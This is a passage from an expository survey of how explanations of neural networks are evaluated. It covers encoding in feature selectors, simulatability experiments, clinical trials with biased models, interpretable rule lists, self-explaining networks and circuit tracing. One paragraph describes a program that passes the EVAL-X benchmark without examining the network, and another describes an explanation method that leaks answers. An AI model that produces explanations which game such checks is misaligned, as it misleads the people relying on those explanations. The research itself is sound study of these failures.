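The mutual information is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. With the paper's α = 20, the penalty in this example is about 2.0 and lowers the selector's score to about −2.5, below −0.61. Estimating the penalty requires additional trained networks, so an explanation that doesn't encode can still be penalized if those networks are inaccurate.

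REAL-X was designed to prevent encoding, but it encoded on every picture in a test where a colour determined whether the upper or the lower animal counted. It had to choose one of four patches, and it always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour. It did better with switches in experiments that limited the number of features less tightly.

Puli and colleagues also asked Llama 3, a language model, to label short reviews and select all the words it relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for a film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. The STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below −0.69, the lowest score that an explanation without encoding should receive here.

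Someone can fool EVAL-X without examining how the network works. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a program that built explanations of film reviews from the network's labels and from how strongly each word correlates with each label. These explanations passed EVAL-X at every length from 10 to 100 words. Such a program would show harsh words for a negative label and kind words for a positive one, whatever the network had used.

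*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes building a predictor only from a method's explanations of the training data, then comparing its predictions with the network's on new inputs. Because the explanations never covered those inputs, the choice of features can't reveal their labels. However, the comparison scores an explanation method as a whole, and a method with a good score could still give a misleading explanation of a particular decision.

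## The view that an explanation should be judged by what it lets people do

A person can take the place of the predictor in that comparison. Someone who has seen a network's explanations and can then predict its output has learned something about the network, whether or not they find the explanations convincing.

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) made the general case for tests of this kind. They complained that researchers relied on "you'll know it when you see it". A researcher might declare that short lists of rules are easy to understand, then develop better rule lists without checking that anyone understands them. This makes it hard to compare different kinds of explanation. If one explanation lists three features and another shows three similar past cases, comparing their lengths doesn't show which is better. But a researcher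 can give each explanation to a different group of people, set both groups the same task, and see which group does better.

The argument starts from why people want explanations. Nobody needs an explanation from a machine that sorts letters by postal code, because its mistakes do little harm and engineers understand the problem well. People need explanations when they can't write down everything they want from a system. A lender may want fair decisions without being able to list every form of unfairness in advance, so it can't measure fairness directly. An explanation is useful to the lender if it helps someone notice an unfair decision, and an experiment can test whether it does.

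The most direct experiment uses the real task, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how much explanations from other people help with the same task. Because such experiments are slow and expensive, they also accept simplified tasks with ordinary volunteers. They accept measures that involve no people, such as the number of features in an explanation, once experiments with people have supported them. On this view, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores are substitutes for evidence from people, and researchers still have to show that explanations with good scores help the people who use them.

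### Predicting what the network will do

Simulatability is how well a person can predict a network's outputs using its explanations. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two ways to test it. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the network's output, even if that output is wrong. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what change to the input would produce a different one. In later experiments, researchers usually make the change themselves and ask the person to predict the new output, which is easier to score.

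For example, suppose people see the three-feature review, network B's output of 1 and the explanation {c}. If they are asked about the same review without its tag, they should predict 0, which is correct. People who see {a, b} instead would probably predict 1, because both words of praise are still there.

Forward simulation fails as a test if the explanation contains the answer, since an explanation that consisted of the label alone would get a perfect score. LIME's explanations often come with the network's predicted probability. Even when the output isn't stated, integrated gradients add up to it whenever the baseline's output is 0, so a reader can add ½, ½ and 0 to get network A's output for the review without knowing anything about how A treats reviews.

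Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining one set of inputs and testing people on another. People could also succeed without understanding the network by always naming the correct label. Hase and Bansal's network for film reviews was right 81% of the time, so this strategy would predict its output 81% of the time. They therefore chose test inputs on which the network was right only half the time, which made the strategy no better than guessing.

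The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Ten took part twice, and 39 tests with 2,166 predictions remained after exclusions. One network labelled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with their outputs and then predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new inputs. The student then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input, its correct label, the network's output and a changed version of the input, and predicted the output for the changed version. They then repeated the prediction with an explanation of the original output. Half of the changes altered the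 output.

Hase and Bansal compared LIME and Anchors with two methods adapted from work on images. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its similarity to a known example, and shows that example. The decision boundary method shows a series of small edits to the input that ends with a different output. They also tested a composite of all four. The table gives the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the explanations. The first two columns combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

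| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant: LIME's 11.3 points on income and the prototype method's 9.5 points in the counterfactual test. Both are uncertain by nearly 9 points in either direction. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, about one would appear significant by chance even if no method worked. Everyone made predictions first without explanations and then with them. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but practice may have contributed, since no group repeated the test without explanations.

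A sufficient reason such as an anchor describes what the network does while certain words are present, so it doesn't help people predict the output once those words are gone. In one example, the network classified a sentence about a "bittersweet" film as positive, and the anchor for that output was the single word "bittersweet". Replacing that word with "teary", along with two other substitutions, made the output negative. After seeing the various explanations, students predicted the new output correctly in just 7 of 13 responses.

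Students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system produced its output. LIME and the composite explanations were among the highest rated, though the composite did not clearly improve students' predictions. On film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. The experiment found no evidence of a link between ratings and usefulness, though a modest one is still possible. This is a problem for anyone who would use ratings to choose explanations that help people understand a network.

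### Why highlights helped with wolves but not with foxes

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger experiment on image classifiers, with 1,150 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. After screening, each of three tasks had about 240 people, divided among eight conditions. Each person took part in only one condition, so nobody could improve by seeing the same images twice.

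People studied five images with the network's outputs and, in most conditions, its explanations. They then predicted the network's output for seven new images, without explanations, and did this three times. They could look back at the images they had studied, so they relied less on memory. Hase and Bansal had not allowed this, and some of their students found it hard to remember what they had learned.

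Colin and colleagues measured usefulness as a ratio:

Utility = accuracy after studying with explanations / accuracy after studying without them

They combined the results of the three rounds into one score. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference.

The first task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, much like the one in the LIME study. The second used a network that distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which few people can do without training. The third used a standard ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. In the wolf and fox tasks, half of the outputs people saw were wrong, so knowing the animals did not help.

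Three of the six attribution methods are new to this report. Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the output falls. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the image, and Grad-CAM builds a coarse map from the values in one of the network's late layers. One control group saw maps that marked visually striking regions and did not depend on the network.

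| Method | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map unrelated to the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

People who studied without explanations predicted about 62% of the outputs on wolves and huskies, compared with 82% for those who saw Grad-CAM's maps. The differences between conditions accounted for about 9% of the variation in people's scores on this task and about 4% on the leaves. No method helped on the foxes. The gradient was among the least useful methods for the wolves and among the most useful for the leaves, so a ranking from one task may not hold for another.

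Colin and colleagues then tested what made some explanations more useful than others, starting with faithfulness. They measured it with a deletion score, removing the highest-scoring pixels step by step and recording how quickly the output fell. Faithfulness did not predict usefulness, and if anything the more faithful methods were slightly less useful. This is a reason not to choose a method by its deletion score alone. However, deletion scores are a doubtful measure of faithfulness for the reasons given earlier, so the result doesn't show that people are better off with unfaithful explanations.

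How alike the highlighted regions looked in the two classes was a better predictor. An attribution shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties matters. A person can see at once what matters if the map shows that a classifier responds to snow, but if it highlights a fox's ears, they still don't know whether the network responds to the ears' width or to how pointed they are. This explanation of the failure on foxes is plausible, but it rests on only six methods and three tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways.

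### Language models as the predictors

Experiments with people are expensive, and some researchers now use language models to make the predictions instead. Hong and Roth (2026) did this in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* to compare attributions put into words with reasons that a language model writes itself. They explained the answers that three small language models (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) gave to questions about Wikipedia passages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how the small model would answer another question about the same passage, first without the explanation and then with it. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions. It is looser than a test that edits a few words, since the whole question changes.

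For the attributions, a program removed or altered parts of the passage to find those that most affected the answer, then inserted the most important sentence or word into a fixed template. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of answers GPT-5-mini predicted exactly, averaged over the three small models.

| Explanation of the original answer | Gain |
|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 |
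| Attribution rewritten fluently by a language model | +2.1 |
| Short justification written after the answer | +3.5 |
| Most important sentence | +13.8 |
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | +21.5 |

Fluent writing did not make the attributions more useful. Showing the three most important sentences raised the gain to 16.9 points. The step-by-step reasoning did best for all three models, and also when DeepSeek-R1 made the predictions for Llama.

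However, much of that gain is not specific to one model. Hong and Roth gave GPT-5-mini one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. One piece of reasoning included the fact that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine. This describes the passage rather than the model, but anyone who reads it can guess that a competent model will not give a founding date for the Eastern office.

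Hong and Roth also trained a smaller model to imitate each of the three, with and without their explanations. Step-by-step reasoning was again the only kind of explanation that helped consistently. Hong and Roth acknowledge that it is still unknown whether language models learn from explanations in the same way as people. A language model can read an explanation of three long sentences with almost no effort, whereas a hurried person might skip it.

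### Making decisions with explanations

Few people need to predict a network's output for its own sake. Doctors, for instance, usually see the output and have to decide whether to follow it. In *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Malcom and Smith describe a randomised trial, published in JAMA in 2023, in which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians recognise a bad model.

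The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read real cases of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be a cause. They diagnosed two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map showing which regions of the chest X-ray influenced each model's output.

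| | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are measured from an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heat maps were about 2 points more accurate than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The true effect could be anything from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so a moderate benefit is possible, but even that would not undo the harm from the biased models.

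These heat maps accurately highlighted signs such as low bone density, which reveals a patient's age but is not evidence of pneumonia. In the LIME study, by contrast, most of the students noticed the snow behind the wolves. They had studied machine learning, and the researchers asked them about the classifier. The clinicians were diagnosing a patient, and many may not have known what a bright patch outside the lungs implied about the model. An accurate explanation can apparently contain a warning that nobody acts on.

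Explanations seem to add little even when the AI is not deliberately biased. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons who each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI's predictions raised clinicians' accuracy on skin cancer from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations made the clinicians more confident but not significantly more accurate. Comparing unaided clinicians only with those who had both the AI and its explanations would have made the whole improvement appear to come from the explanations.

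Convincing explanations can also make people accept mistakes. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, studied this with BERT, which answered questions by finding the answers in short passages. They first asked 40 people to answer such questions and explain their answers, by highlighting words or in writing. Another 136 people then judged whether answers to such questions were correct. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and everyone was told that the answers and explanations came from an AI. Depending on their group, participants saw the human explanations, highlights computed from BERT, sentences from ChatGPT or no explanation.

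People recognised 95% of the correct answers as correct, but only 52% of the wrong answers as wrong. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy. Among the groups that judged the same set of answers, accuracy was 81% with highlights from integrated gradients, 79% with no explanation and 72% with human highlights. People nevertheless rated the human highlights 1.2 points higher for helpfulness than those from integrated gradients, on a five-point scale.

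People who trusted the AI more tended to judge fewer answers correctly (correlation −0.38). Distrust was bound to help to some extent because half of the answers were wrong, and it would help less with a system that was right 95% of the time. Pafla and colleagues suggest that the unhelpful highlights made people check the passage more carefully. This is only a guess, since each group had about 15 people and the differences in accuracy could be due to chance. The ChatGPT condition also provides no evidence about BERT, because ChatGPT received only the passage, question and answer, and an instruction to explain why the answer was correct.

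Haag (2025) combined earlier experiments in *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* and found that people do better with AI support that includes explanations, but that the explanations are not the main reason for the improvement. The type of explanation made little difference, and studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

One reason may be that people in these experiments often have no chance to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses 74 studies for synergy, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. Explanations tended to help when people found out afterwards whether a decision had been right. Without that feedback, explanations were associated with negative synergy. The participants in the BERT study, for example, never learned which answers were correct,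 so they couldn't discover whether a certain kind of highlight usually accompanied a mistake.

### Better decisions from meaningless highlights

Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system, which highlights random words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong, relies on learning of this kind. Suppose the model chooses between two labels and is right 80% of the time. People who always follow it are right equally often. Once they learn to choose the other label whenever punctuation is highlighted, they are always right. Judged by the decisions people make, the explanation is perfect, even though the highlighted words played no part in any output.

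Jacovi and Goldberg add that real systems could benefit from a weaker form of the same effect. They argue that any correlation between how plausible the explanations look and how often the model is right will improve people's decisions. This is slightly too strong, because the correlation also has to be large enough to change what people do. Suppose the system gets 80 of 100 outputs right, and highlights punctuation for 30% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones. It would highlight punctuation for 34 outputs, and 24 of those would be right. Switching the labels on those 34 would do more harm than good, and people who relied on their own judgement instead would do better only if they were right more than 71% of the time on those cases.

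The objection matters less if people only want to make good decisions. A doctor might welcome a reliable signal that the model is wrong, whatever form it takes. But a lender couldn't use such highlights to tell applicants why it had rejected them, and a developer couldn't use them to find the cause of an error.

A defender of usefulness can reply that prediction is a harder test than decision-making, but this is true only of some prediction tests. If people can see the highlights during forward simulation, and can tell for themselves whether a film review is positive, highlighted punctuation shows them that the model chose the other label. They would predict every output correctly, even in a balanced set of inputs. But random words and punctuation are useless once the test hides the explanations, as Colin and colleagues did, or changes the input. In Hase and Bansal's counterfactual test,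 people already know whether the original output was right. The highlights only repeat this, and don't show what the model will do when a word changes.

The reply therefore succeeds against the invented system. How well it works against less obvious falsehoods depends on which changes the experimenter tries. Suppose someone believes {a, b} for network B and expects a positive output whenever either word of praise is present. If the experimenter deletes only "brilliant" or only "moving", this person predicts 1 both times and is right, because the tag is still there. Across all seven possible changes to the review, the same belief gives the right prediction only three times. Random changes would usually expose the false belief, but a small set of natural-looking edits might not.

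Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, build this dependence into their account. Goldberg co-wrote both this paper and the objection. They call an explanation effective if it gives a person an understanding that further examples of the system's behaviour don't contradict. They describe the effort put into looking for contradictions as a budget, a practical choice they leave to society or regulators. A person who finds a contradiction can revise their understanding and test it again, so a contradiction is not in itself a failure. For example, someone who believed {a, b} could see that deleting the tag changes network B's output, and start to suspect the tag.

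Their definition doesn't require the explanation to be correct in any other sense. If two networks give the same outputs on every input but compute them differently, one explanation could let people predict both perfectly while describing the computation of only one. So prediction on changed inputs tests whether an explanation is true of the network's behaviour, but it cannot test what the explanation implies about the network's internal steps.

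Hong and Roth's results show another gap in the reply. An explanation can improve predictions by teaching people about the task, because a network that is usually right will usually give the answer a well-informed person expects. Hase and Bansal's balanced inputs make that knowledge much less useful for prediction. Another remedy is to compare each explanation with one from a different network. By that comparison, about 6 of the 24 points gained from Llama's reasoning are specific to Llama.

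A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The fox experiment can't show whether the maps were wrong about the network or were right but too vague for people to use.

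## The view that the explanation must be part of the computation

The maps in the fox experiment played no part in the network's decisions, so even an entirely false map would have left its outputs unchanged. Some researchers think explanations of this kind will always be doubtful. They want a network to calculate each output from its explanation, so that the explanation is a step in the decision.

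### Why an explanation made afterwards must be wrong somewhere

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a network "must be wrong". Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates most of what the network does. If the simpler model matched the network on every input, nobody would need the network, and if it doesn't, it is wrong about some inputs.

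An explanation model that agrees with the network on 90% of inputs is therefore wrong on the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that people can't trust it. These errors are easy to find by running both models on an input and comparing their outputs. It is much harder to notice when the two models agree for different reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem.

Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. According to Rudin, COMPAS may depend only on things that correlate with race, such as age and criminal history. The explanation "This person will be arrested because they are black" could then predict the score quite accurately even though COMPAS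 never used race.

The argument that explanations must be wrong is weaker for single decisions. "The word 'brilliant' is enough" is exactly true of network A on the example review, yet this explanation can't replace A, because it gives no output for reviews without that word. Rudin's other objection is that such explanations can leave out too much. In one example, the map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks nearly the same as the map for a flute. Both maps may be right about which parts of the picture the network uses, but neither explains why it classified the picture as a husky.

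Rudin recommends models that people can read in full. One program, CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases the rules get wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. On data from Broward County in Florida, CORELS found three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else, the prediction is no arrest. These rules have error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A person who asks for the reason can be shown the rule that applied, which is the whole calculation behind the prediction.

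This comparison is weak evidence about neural networks, however, because COMPAS isn't one. Experts designed it, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The claim that readable models are just as accurate is also most convincing for tables of meaningful facts. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different methods differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped the team correct the data. For images, Rudin accepts that deep networks are much more accurate, and claims only that some kinds of interpretability can be built into them without making them less accurate.

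Rudin suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would only require companies to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task.

### Networks that add up their own explanations

A weighted sum is easy to read, but too simple for many tasks. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum and let its weights change from one input to the next:

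f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

Each hᵢ(x) measures how strongly a concept is present in the input, and θᵢ(x) is that concept's weight for this input. The explanation is the list of concepts and weights. A neural network computes the weights, so the whole model can be nearly as powerful as any other network.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola point out that without further limits it would also be no easier to interpret. Network B shows why. Let the three concepts be the features themselves, and let the weights be

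θ(x) = (c, (1 − a)c, (1 − a)(1 − b))

The weighted sum of the features is exactly c, so this network is equivalent to network B. On the full review, the weights are (1, 0, 0). The explanation therefore attributes the output entirely to "brilliant", and the network does compute its output by adding up those contributions. But the tag also affects the output, because it determines the weight of "brilliant" before the sum is taken.

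To prevent this, training adds a penalty when the weights differ from the way the output actually responds to small changes. If the concepts are the input features, the penalty is

‖∇f(x) − θ(x)‖

where ∇f(x) is the gradient. For network B the gradient is (0, 0, 1), so the disguised weights have a penalty of √2, or about 1.41, while the honest weights (0, 0, 1) have none.

The penalty works less well for network A, whose gradient on the full review is (0, 0, 0) even though the weights must add up to the output of 1. The natural explanation (½, ½, 0) has a penalty of 0.71, but (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) has a lower one, 0.58, despite giving a third of the credit to a tag that doesn't affect A's output. In practice, the penalty would also push training away from functions like A and towards ones that behave more like a weighted sum near each input.

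This didn't reduce accuracy much in the experiments, which were on fairly easy tasks. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% without the penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one. On the COMPAS data, a self-explaining network reached 82.0%, compared with 78.5% for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum with fixed weights. On CIFAR-10 it reached 78.6%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as normal for a network of that size. When the input changed slightly, its explanations also changed less than those of LIME, SHAP and the other methods they tried.

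Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, set a stricter condition. They call an explanation aligned if the network produces it before the output, then combines it with features whose meaning is clear in one simple operation. Their Pointwise-interpretable Networks, or PiNets, compute

y = a + Σ π_d(x) z_d

where z_d is a feature such as the brightness of pixel d, π_d(x) is its weight and a is a constant. An encoder extracts information from the picture, and a decoder turns it into a map of weights. The network then takes what Lobet and Chiaromonte call a second look, multiplying the map by the picture, and adds up the result.

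The disguised version of network B satisfies this definition. Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that alignment is not enough, so they also test sufficiency by running the network on the picture multiplied by its map. For the disguised network, this product is (1, 0, 0), the word "brilliant" alone. The output falls from 1 to 0, so the explanation fails the test.

They tested PiNets on artificial pictures of squares, circles and triangles. The networks had to detect whether a picture contained a triangle, and a good map would mark the triangle's pixels. They trained 30 networks of each type, using 1,000 pictures per network and holding back 200 of those to check progress. With a poorly chosen decoder, the networks were very accurate but their maps looked random, because the decoder had only passed on the answer in a form that added up to the right total. With a decoder suited to pictures, the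 maps found the triangles, although the networks were never given the triangles' locations.

Lobet and Chiaromonte compared these maps with Grad-CAM's maps of ordinary networks. PiNets did better on the raw maps. When they turned each map into a yes-or-no marking at the best cut-off, PiNets needed extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM. Choosing that cut-off required the true outlines of the triangles, which are rarely available in practice. Showing the network 25 true outlines during training made its markings almost perfect.

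A second experiment used satellite images of floods. The PiNet learned only from the total area of water in each image, but had to produce that total by adding up a map. Its map included 80% of the flooded area, compared with 90% for a network trained on hand-drawn maps. The overlap with the hand-drawn water (intersection over union) was 0.256 for the PiNet and 0.332 for the other network. A more demanding task can therefore make the map more informative, since a network can't estimate the total area from a single telling patch.

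### A language model built around concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the same idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters. They require an explanation to satisfy two conditions, among others, which together amount to their definition of faithfulness:

- Agreement means that the explanation predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model. The predicted change in a word's score may differ from the actual change by at most a tolerance ξ.
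- Validity means that the intervention is of a kind the model met in training, so that its response reflects something it learned.

Just before its output, Steerling-8B splits the score ℓ_y of each possible next word y into contributions from concepts:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

Here φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is a remainder that no concept explains. If "state elections" contributes 2 to the score of "ballot", removing it lowers that score by 2, so the explanation agrees perfectly with the model for this kind of change. The concepts would explain little if the remainder made up most of the score, so training penalises this.

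The importance of an input word is how much the score falls when a mask replaces it. Madsen and colleagues address the objection that Hase and colleagues raised about mask symbols. Steerling-8B learns by filling in randomly masked words, so it has already processed masked text during training.

Like infidelity, agreement still depends on which changes the explanation has to predict. For network A, masking one word at a time gives every feature of the full review an importance of 0, which wrongly implies that masking both words of praise would have no effect.

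The concepts come from a library of 33,732 that Madsen and colleagues built before training. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, and programs grouped the tags, named the groups and merged duplicates. A smaller model then used the library to label the training text. Steerling-8B trained on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), then on another 150 billion with more code and mathematics.

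Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. This comparison can't separate the effect of the concepts from that of the shorter training, so Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The concepts lowered performance slightly, and the loss didn't grow with scale. This is good evidence against the idea that interpretability must reduce performance more as models improve, though only for this limited kind of interpretability. The explanation starts at the concepts, so the many layers that compute them from the text remain as opaque as before.

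### Tracing the steps behind one output

Anyone with the network can inspect those layers and record every arithmetic operation behind an output, and the record will always be true. The record has three steps for network A (add a and b, multiply a by b, and subtract the product from the sum) and about ten billion for ResNet.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call it a paradox that researchers know everything about a network's individual operations and still don't understand the network. They argue that understanding requires a shorter description that captures the regularities. Such a description is faithful in behaviour if it gives the same outputs as the network, and faithful in explanation if its intermediate steps also match.

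Researchers at the company Anthropic try to shorten the record for one prompt at a time with attribution graphs. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in four steps:

1. They train a replacement for part of the language model. Attention layers move information between words, and other layers process it at each word. The replacement imitates these other layers using millions of features, only a few of which are active on any one word. People can often tell what a feature responds to, such as mentions of Texas.
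2. They correct the replacement for the prompt. They add error terms for everything it gets wrong and copy the attention weights from the original model.
3. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The contribution is the feature's activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the contributions to a feature add up to its total input.
4. They remove the parts that matter least to the output, and group similar features by hand.

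Without the corrections, the best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original in 50% of cases, tested on words that the original had predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the corrections, the outputs match exactly, but this is not evidence that the graph is accurate, because the corrections would make up the difference however bad the features were.

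The third step resembles an attribution, but it applies to every stage instead of only the input. Because the attention weights are copied, the graph can show what information moved between words but not why it moved. Pruning typically removes nine tenths of the features and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. The result can still have hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so people simplify it further in the last step.

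*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce the answer. The graph also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to reason in two steps and use a shortcut at the same time.

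Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the original. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state influences the answer, since a memorised link between Dallas and Austin alone would not explain why the model named California's capital.

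Other tests gave more mixed results. To add 36 and 59, Haiku seems to work out the last digit and the approximate size of the sum separately. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the actual effect of removing the earlier feature. The replacement also predicted the effects of a change fairly well one layer later, but its errors grew over later layers.

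Some of the tests are less independent than they look, because the procedure holds certain layers fixed during an intervention, which guarantees some of the predicted effects. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and give most weight to changes in the model's final output. They also suppress features by setting them to negative values, although a feature's activity is normally never negative. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition would rule this out, since such states never occurred in the original model's training.

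Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as successes, but say even these reveal only a small part of what the model does. Rudin's argument applies here too, because the replacement is a simpler model that researchers fit after training, and it is wrong in places. Its advantage is that it makes claims about intermediate steps, which researchers can test one by one.

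Later work has mainly made the method easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for producing the graphs on open models. *Circuit-Tracer* (2025) describes a library that finds, displays and tests such circuits, and reports tests on models with up to 14 billion parameters. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* aims to reduce the manual work, but its evidence comes from short factual prompts on one small model, and it doesn't yet explain attention either.

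### Built-in explanations also need testing

Jacovi and Goldberg reply to Rudin that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has verified it. They want built-in explanations to face the same tests of faithfulness as any others. Their example is attention weights, which some researchers had treated as inherently interpretable. These weights are part of the computation because they set how much each word's internal value counts.

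Several papers in 2019 cast doubt on this. Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would give a similar decision on the same input. Wiegreffe and Pinter criticised their approach and trained whole networks to imitate the original network's decisions while giving different explanations. This is a fairer test, since changing the weights by hand can produce combinations that the network would never compute. Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the explanations carried useful information about the network, so the dispute didn't show that attention weights are worthless.

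The weights could mislead. If three words all have an internal value of 0.9, any weights that add up to 1 give a total of 0.9, so the weights don't explain why the total is high. Earlier layers may also have mixed information from different words. If they have copied the website's tag into the internal value for "brilliant", a network can put all its attention on "brilliant" and still respond only to the tag, as in the disguised version of network B. This mixing may help explain why attention did worse than random scores in one of DeYoung and colleagues' tests.

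The warning doesn't apply equally to everything Rudin recommends. The three rules for predicting arrests need no test of faithfulness, because they are the entire model. A self-explaining network, a PiNet and Steerling-8B all compute their weights or concepts with a large network that nobody can read. Being part of the computation guarantees that their explanations describe the last step accurately, but tests are needed to establish the rest.

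### Whether a concept means what its label says

The last step is also only as informative as the names of the things it adds up. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola name a learned concept by looking at the training pictures that activate it most. One concept in their digit network seems to represent diagonal strokes, because those pictures are mostly 7s. But most 7s also have a horizontal bar, and the pictures alone can't show which of the two the network detects. Attribution graphs depend on similar judgements. Ameisen and colleagues' group of features for Michael Jordan includes one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy".

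Lobet and Chiaromonte avoid the problem by using pixels instead of learned concepts, since there is no dispute about what a pixel is. However, this brings back the difficulty with the foxes, because a map of pixels could highlight their ears but not explain them.

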